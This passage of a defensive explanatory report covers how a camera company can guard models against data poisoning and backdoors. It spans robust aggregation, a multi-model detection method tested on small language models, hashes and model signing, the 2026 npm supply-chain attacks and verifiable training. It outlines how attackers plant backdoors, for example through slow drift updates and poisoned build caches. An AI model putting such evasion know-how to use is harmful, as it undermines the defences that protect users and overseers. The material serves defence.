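The computation Krum needs grows with the square of the number of devices, because it compares every pair of updates. But if a forward pass takes 300 million multiplications, even 50 trillion multiplications equal only about 170,000 passes, far fewer than one trigger search in the cloud takes. Memory may be a greater constraint, because a server that averages updates can add them up as they arrive, while one that compares 10,000 complete updates has to store about 40 GB at full precision.

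### Why unusual devices look like attackers

All three rules assume that honest devices send similar updates. Dang and colleagues explain that this assumption often fails, because each device learns from its own surroundings. Suppose 95 of 100 cameras are in suburbs and 5 are on farms, and one of the model's weights helps it recognise horses. The farm cameras send updates that raise this weight by 0.5, and the others send updates that leave it unchanged. The average change is 0.025, so the model learns a little about horses. The median is zero, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the five highest and five lowest values. The server would receive the same numbers if five attackers were trying to plant a backdoor.

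The company therefore has to choose between ignoring some honest customers and letting in some attackers. Averaging small random groups of updates before applying the rule partly helps, because it makes honest updates look more alike, but it also spreads each attacker's contribution over a group. An attacker can also exploit the variety among honest updates by sending small changes that stay within the normal range and add up over many rounds.

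Privacy measures can make the problem worse. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to reveal only the sum of the devices' updates, so the server can't compare individual updates without an additional mechanism. None of the three rules protects against a compromised server, which could alter the result or send different models to different devices.

The company could also look for evidence outside the updates. In a small study with a Raspberry Pi, Kuchida found that training on poisoned data raised the device's temperature and processor use, and proposed monitoring both. These readings are easy to collect, but sunlight can also heat a device, and an attacker who controls the device can fake the readings.

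### Comparing several models in training

*Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (Behfar and Mortier, June 2026) proposes a method called Multi-Model Rotation. The server trains several copies of a small model at once. In each round, it assigns a random group of devices to each copy, and the groups may overlap. It then compares the copies' weights and their errors on a shared set of test prompts. If one copy drifts from the others, the server investigates the devices that trained it and can exclude them or restore an earlier checkpoint.

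The method works because random groups usually contain different numbers of attackers. Suppose a share p of devices add the same push b to their updates, and n devices train each copy. After one round, the expected squared distance between two copies is

(2η² ÷ n) · [p(1 − p)‖b‖² + p·v_m + (1 − p)·v_h]

Here η is the step size, and v_m and v_h measure how much the updates of malicious and honest devices vary among themselves. The part in square brackets rises from 1 to 1.81 if a tenth of the devices are malicious, the push has length 3, and both variances are 1. An attacker who pushes a tenth as hard raises the bracketed part by less than 1%, which the server could not distinguish from ordinary variation. Honest devices with unusual data increase v_h, so they cause problems here too.

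Behfar and Mortier tested Multi-Model Rotation with three copies of the model and 100 simulated devices on one workstation. Its AUC for detecting backdoor attacks settled between about 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how many devices took part in each round. A detector based on trimmed means and update size settled between about 0.5 and 0.7, and Flanders, which looks for changes in each device's behaviour over time, settled at about 0.55 to 0.6. Against attackers who shifted the model slowly, Multi-Model Rotation scored only 0.3 to 0.45, worse than guessing. The training text consisted of a short list of sentence openings and three trigger phrases, so results with real users' data could be quite different.

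The server compares three pairs of models in each check, however many devices there are, while Krum would compare 4,950 pairs of updates from 100 devices. In the experiment, Multi-Model Rotation ran faster and used less memory than the other methods. It also ran faster and used less memory than training without a defence, which is hard to explain because it keeps three models instead of one. These figures are therefore a poor guide to its real overhead. They also leave out battery use, because the devices were simulated.

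The workload on a real device would depend on how the server forms the groups. If they don't overlap, each device trains one copy, as it would without the defence, but each copy learns from only a third of the participants and may need more training rounds. If a device belongs to two groups, it has to download, train and upload two copies. The company could avoid running three models on each camera by combining the copies into one before release, but it would have to test the combined model for backdoors again.

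## What do access controls, signatures and records of origin add?

The defences described so far detect poison or limit the harm it does. A company can also make poison harder to insert by restricting who can change the training data, the software and the finished model, and by recording every change. These measures don't change the learning algorithm, so they don't reduce clean accuracy unless they also shrink the training set.

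### Controlling changes to the training data

If every employee and labelling contractor can edit the camera company's million photographs, one stolen login is enough to change 250 labels. The company can limit contractors to the photographs they are labelling and require a second person to approve changes to the master copy. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, also recommends an append-only record, in which nobody can alter earlier entries. Each person signs the changes they make. If the company later learns that somebody stole a contractor's login, it can find and reverse every change made with that login.

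Hashes, which are short codes calculated from files, protect data that comes from elsewhere. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size, and its design makes it impractical to find two files with the same hash. The publisher of an image list can include a hash beside each web address, and the company can discard any download whose hash doesn't match. An attacker who buys an expired domain then can't swap the images on it unnoticed.

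Checking the hashes takes little computation. A million photographs of 200 KB each come to 200 GB, which a computer that hashes 500 MB per second can check in about seven minutes. The list of hashes takes up 32 MB. However, the check rejects harmless images that a website has resized, and it passes images that were already poisoned when the publisher hashed them.

Pages that the company collects from the open web have no trusted earlier version to compare them with. The NSA suggests accepting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the company would probably lose most original photographs, since few appear in more than one place.

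### How a camera rejects a replaced model

A hash alone can't protect a model on its way to a camera, because an attacker who replaces the model could replace the hash too. The company therefore signs the hash. It uses a private key, which it keeps secret, and each camera leaves the factory with the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. An update then works as follows:

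1. The company hashes the exact file it has tested, after quantisation.
2. It signs a short record containing that hash and a version number.
3. The camera downloads the model and the record, and checks the record's signature with the public key.
4. It hashes the model and compares the result with the hash in the record.
5. It installs the model if both checks pass and the version is newer than the one it has. Otherwise it keeps the old model.

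If somebody swaps the model at a gateway, step 4 fails. If they also change the hash in the record, step 3 fails. The version number stops them from sending an old release that the company signed before it discovered a backdoor.

If the camera's processor hashes 5 MB per second and takes 50 milliseconds to check a signature, checking a 5 MB model takes 1.05 seconds, or about 13 seconds a year with monthly releases. The light check on every image in the earlier example adds ten forward passes a day, or 73 seconds a year at 20 milliseconds each. The camera can hash the file in small pieces, so it uses only a few kilobytes of working memory, but it needs another 5 MB of storage to hold the new model until the checks are complete.

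Ed25519, a common type of signature, takes 64 bytes, and its public key takes 32. The NSA recommends larger, quantum-resistant signatures for training data. The smallest version of the US standard ML-DSA has a 2,420-byte signature and a 1,312-byte public key. A camera has room for these, but they could be a burden for a sensor with only a few tens of kilobytes of memory.

The company should also check the signature on any base checkpoint it downloads. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for this from the Open Source Security Foundation. The tool works with models of any format or size. Sigstore, one of the signing systems it supports, ties the signature to an identity such as an email account and records each signing in a public log. The package page for *model-signing 1.1.1* describes the same two checks as in steps 3 and 4.

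The company has to specify whose signature it expects. Someone who registers an abandoned Hugging Face account name could sign a replacement model with their own identity, and the signature would be valid. The check would reject the model only if the company had required the original publisher's signature.

The file format also matters, because many checkpoints use Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program loads the file. The safetensors format stores only the weights and a description of them, so loading it runs no code from the file. Using safetensors would stop malicious code hidden in a checkpoint file, provided the company also refuses any separate scripts that come with the model. It doesn't stop a backdoor in the weights, because that kind of backdoor consists only of numbers.

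### Malware with valid signatures

A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the training data were clean. If poisoned photographs get past the company's filters and tests, the company will sign the backdoored model and every camera will accept it.

More detailed records have the same limitation, as two attacks showed in 2026. Both involved packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry. Many npm packages carry a build attestation, a signed statement of which source repository and automated process produced them.

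On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of web development tools. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, this took about six minutes. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the project that defines a widely used set of security levels for software builds, explains how they did it:

1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. A badly configured automatic check ran their code with the project's own permissions.
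2. That code put malicious files in a cache that the genuine release process later used.
3. During the release, the malicious files copied a temporary login token from the machine's memory and used it to sign and publish the packages.

The attestations named the correct repository and release process, and nobody could have told them apart from those on genuine packages. Several news reports said the malicious packages met SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA disputes this, because npm's attestations meet only Level 2, which doesn't require the build system to isolate one build from another. Level 3 requires that isolation, which would have blocked the poisoned cache.

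The second attack came to light on 1 June. Microsoft (2026) found 32 malicious packages under a Red Hat name and reported that they carried authentic provenance signatures. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to a GitHub account that the attackers had taken over through a malicious code editor extension. Unit 42 reports that the attackers used this account to bypass code review and start the normal release process. The provenance records were accurate because Red Hat's own build system had produced the malware.

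Attestations can still expose less thorough attackers. During the May campaign, an attacker published a malicious version of a Python package from the AI company Mistral. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026) records that the official repository contained no matching source code or release run. A customer who required an attestation from that repository would have rejected the package. Mistral (2026) reports that the package was available for about three hours.

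Independent rebuilding can catch some attacks that attestations miss. A second party builds the package from the same source on separate machines and compares the results. In the TanStack attack, the malware came from the cache, so a clean rebuild would have produced a different file. A rebuild would probably not have exposed the Red Hat attack, because the attackers had changed the source.

The malware in these attacks stole passwords and other credentials, and none of the reports describes a corrupted model. But a training pipeline could fail in the same way. If an attacker alters the training software or a cached copy of the data, the pipeline will sign the resulting backdoored model as usual. The company can reduce this risk by keeping the signing key on a machine that training jobs cannot reach. It should also raise an alarm when a failed run publishes something. Both TanStack releases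 came from failed runs, and SLSA estimates that such an alarm would have revealed the attack within minutes.

### Checking how a model was trained

The company can record each training run in a signed log that lists the hashes of the dataset, the base checkpoint, the software and the finished model, along with the settings and random seed. If the company later learns that an attacker bought one of its source domains in March, it can find every release that used images from that domain after the sale. Signing only the model file doesn't make this search possible. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that Sigstore does not cover the origin of training data.

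This kind of log is less useful when the company pays a cloud service to train the model, because a dishonest service can write a false log. The company then needs evidence that the service can't easily fake.

Confidential computing provides this through hardware. The processor encrypts the training job's memory and detects tampering, so even the provider's staff cannot read or alter it. When the job starts, the processor signs a measurement, similar to a hash, of the software it has loaded. The company releases the key that decrypts its data only if this matches the measurement of the program it agreed to. If the program also hashes the data it reads and the model it produces, the company gets a reliable record linking the two.

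Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, timed training on eight data-centre graphics processors with the protection on and off:

| Model | Ordinary step | Protected step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% |
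| About 43 billion parameters, only partly active at each step | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% |

The protection also reserved 700 MB of memory on each processor, out of more than 180 GB. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential computing company, say that energy use did not rise because the processors draw less power while they wait. That would require average power to fall by about 12% during a step that takes 13% longer. They did not measure start-up time, attestation checks or training across several machines, or test whether the protection can be broken.

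All the extra training time came from encrypting traffic between the processors. The camera company's model fits on one processor, so its overhead could be lower, but nobody measured this. The company's photographs would still have to cross an encrypted link, which carried about 10 GB per second in the tests. Sending a million uncompressed pictures of 150 KB each in every one of 100 training rounds would mean transferring 15 TB, which would take about 25 minutes at that speed.

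The company still has to trust the chip makers and the program itself. If the program includes a compromised library, the hardware will correctly report that the agreed program ran.

A proof of training relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The service first commits to the data and the starting weights by publishing short codes that prevent it from changing either later. It then produces a proof that each update followed the agreed rule, without revealing the data. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that checking such a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing it takes far longer. For one system that fine-tunes a small set of added weights in models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a single step took 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take 34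 to 69 hours.

Another system proves that a service used differentially private training (DP-SGD). Proving this took 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, for models with up to 11.2 million weights. If the camera company trained a model in that size range on a million photographs for 100 rounds, the proofs would take between one and 27 years on a single core.

Proofs that require less computation also establish less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets an auditor choose some inputs and check that the committed model achieves the claimed score on them. Xia and colleagues report that this took about two minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model, however long the model had trained. But this check, like other tests of clean accuracy, can miss a backdoor.

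A company with a small model can repeat some of the training. The service saves a checkpoint after each of the 100 rounds, and the company picks ten rounds at random, reruns each from the checkpoint before it and compares the results. This takes 30 million forward passes, as many as one heavy scan in the earlier example. The company has a 90% chance of rerunning at least one tampered round if the service tampered with 20, but only a 10% chance if it planted the backdoor in a single round. Rerunning all 100 would include every tampered round. However, different machines can round numbers differently, so the company has to use software that makes training reproducible or allow for small differences, which might hide careful tampering.

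| Method | Extra cost | What the company has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | 11% to 24% more time on eight processors | The chip makers and the agreed program |
| Rerunning 10 of 100 rounds | 30 million forward passes | That the sample includes a tampered round |
| Rerunning everything | 300 million forward passes | The machines used for the rerun |
| Proof of every step | About 1,000 times the training time in one system | The proof method and its software |

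All four methods check only that the service trained on the agreed data. If the company supplied 250 poisoned photographs, an honest service will train on them and pass every check.

### What official guidance and the law ask for

NIST, the standards institute that published the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, calls it voluntary guidance. Small operators can use the taxonomy's list of attack targets to check whether they have considered the data, labels, weights and training code separately.

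The NSA guidance is more specific but is also advice. Of its ten practices, a small operator can use free tools to adopt hashes, signatures, access limits and a record of data sources. It should also ask the supplier of any dataset or base model to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. This certificate would be weak evidence, because a supplier that had failed to find the poison could still sign it honestly. The agencies advise organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't check it properly. For the camera company, that could mean taking its own photographs or buying them.

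Two pieces of the agencies' advice don't work well against backdoors. The agencies recommend adding clean data to outnumber the poison, but the 250-document experiments suggest that this helps little. They also say that sudden changes in a model's performance suggest an attack, while gradual ones suggest ordinary changes in the data, but a backdoor may not change performance in either way.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pre-trained components. This would cover a poisoned base checkpoint. The article does not prescribe a particular defence or set a maximum attack success rate.

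These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as some kinds of biometric identification and safety components of critical infrastructure (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For high-risk AI built into regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, 2026).

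A home camera that only distinguishes people from vans and dogs would probably not count as high-risk. One that used faces to identify passers-by might, and so might a fall detector sold as a medical device. Small companies have no exemption from Article 15, although the Act lets them simplify their technical documentation and calls for security measures that suit the circumstances and risks. The company that sells the system under its own name is mainly responsible, even if the backdoor came from someone else's checkpoint. It will need to show what it did about poisoning, and signed logs and saved test results would be useful evidence.
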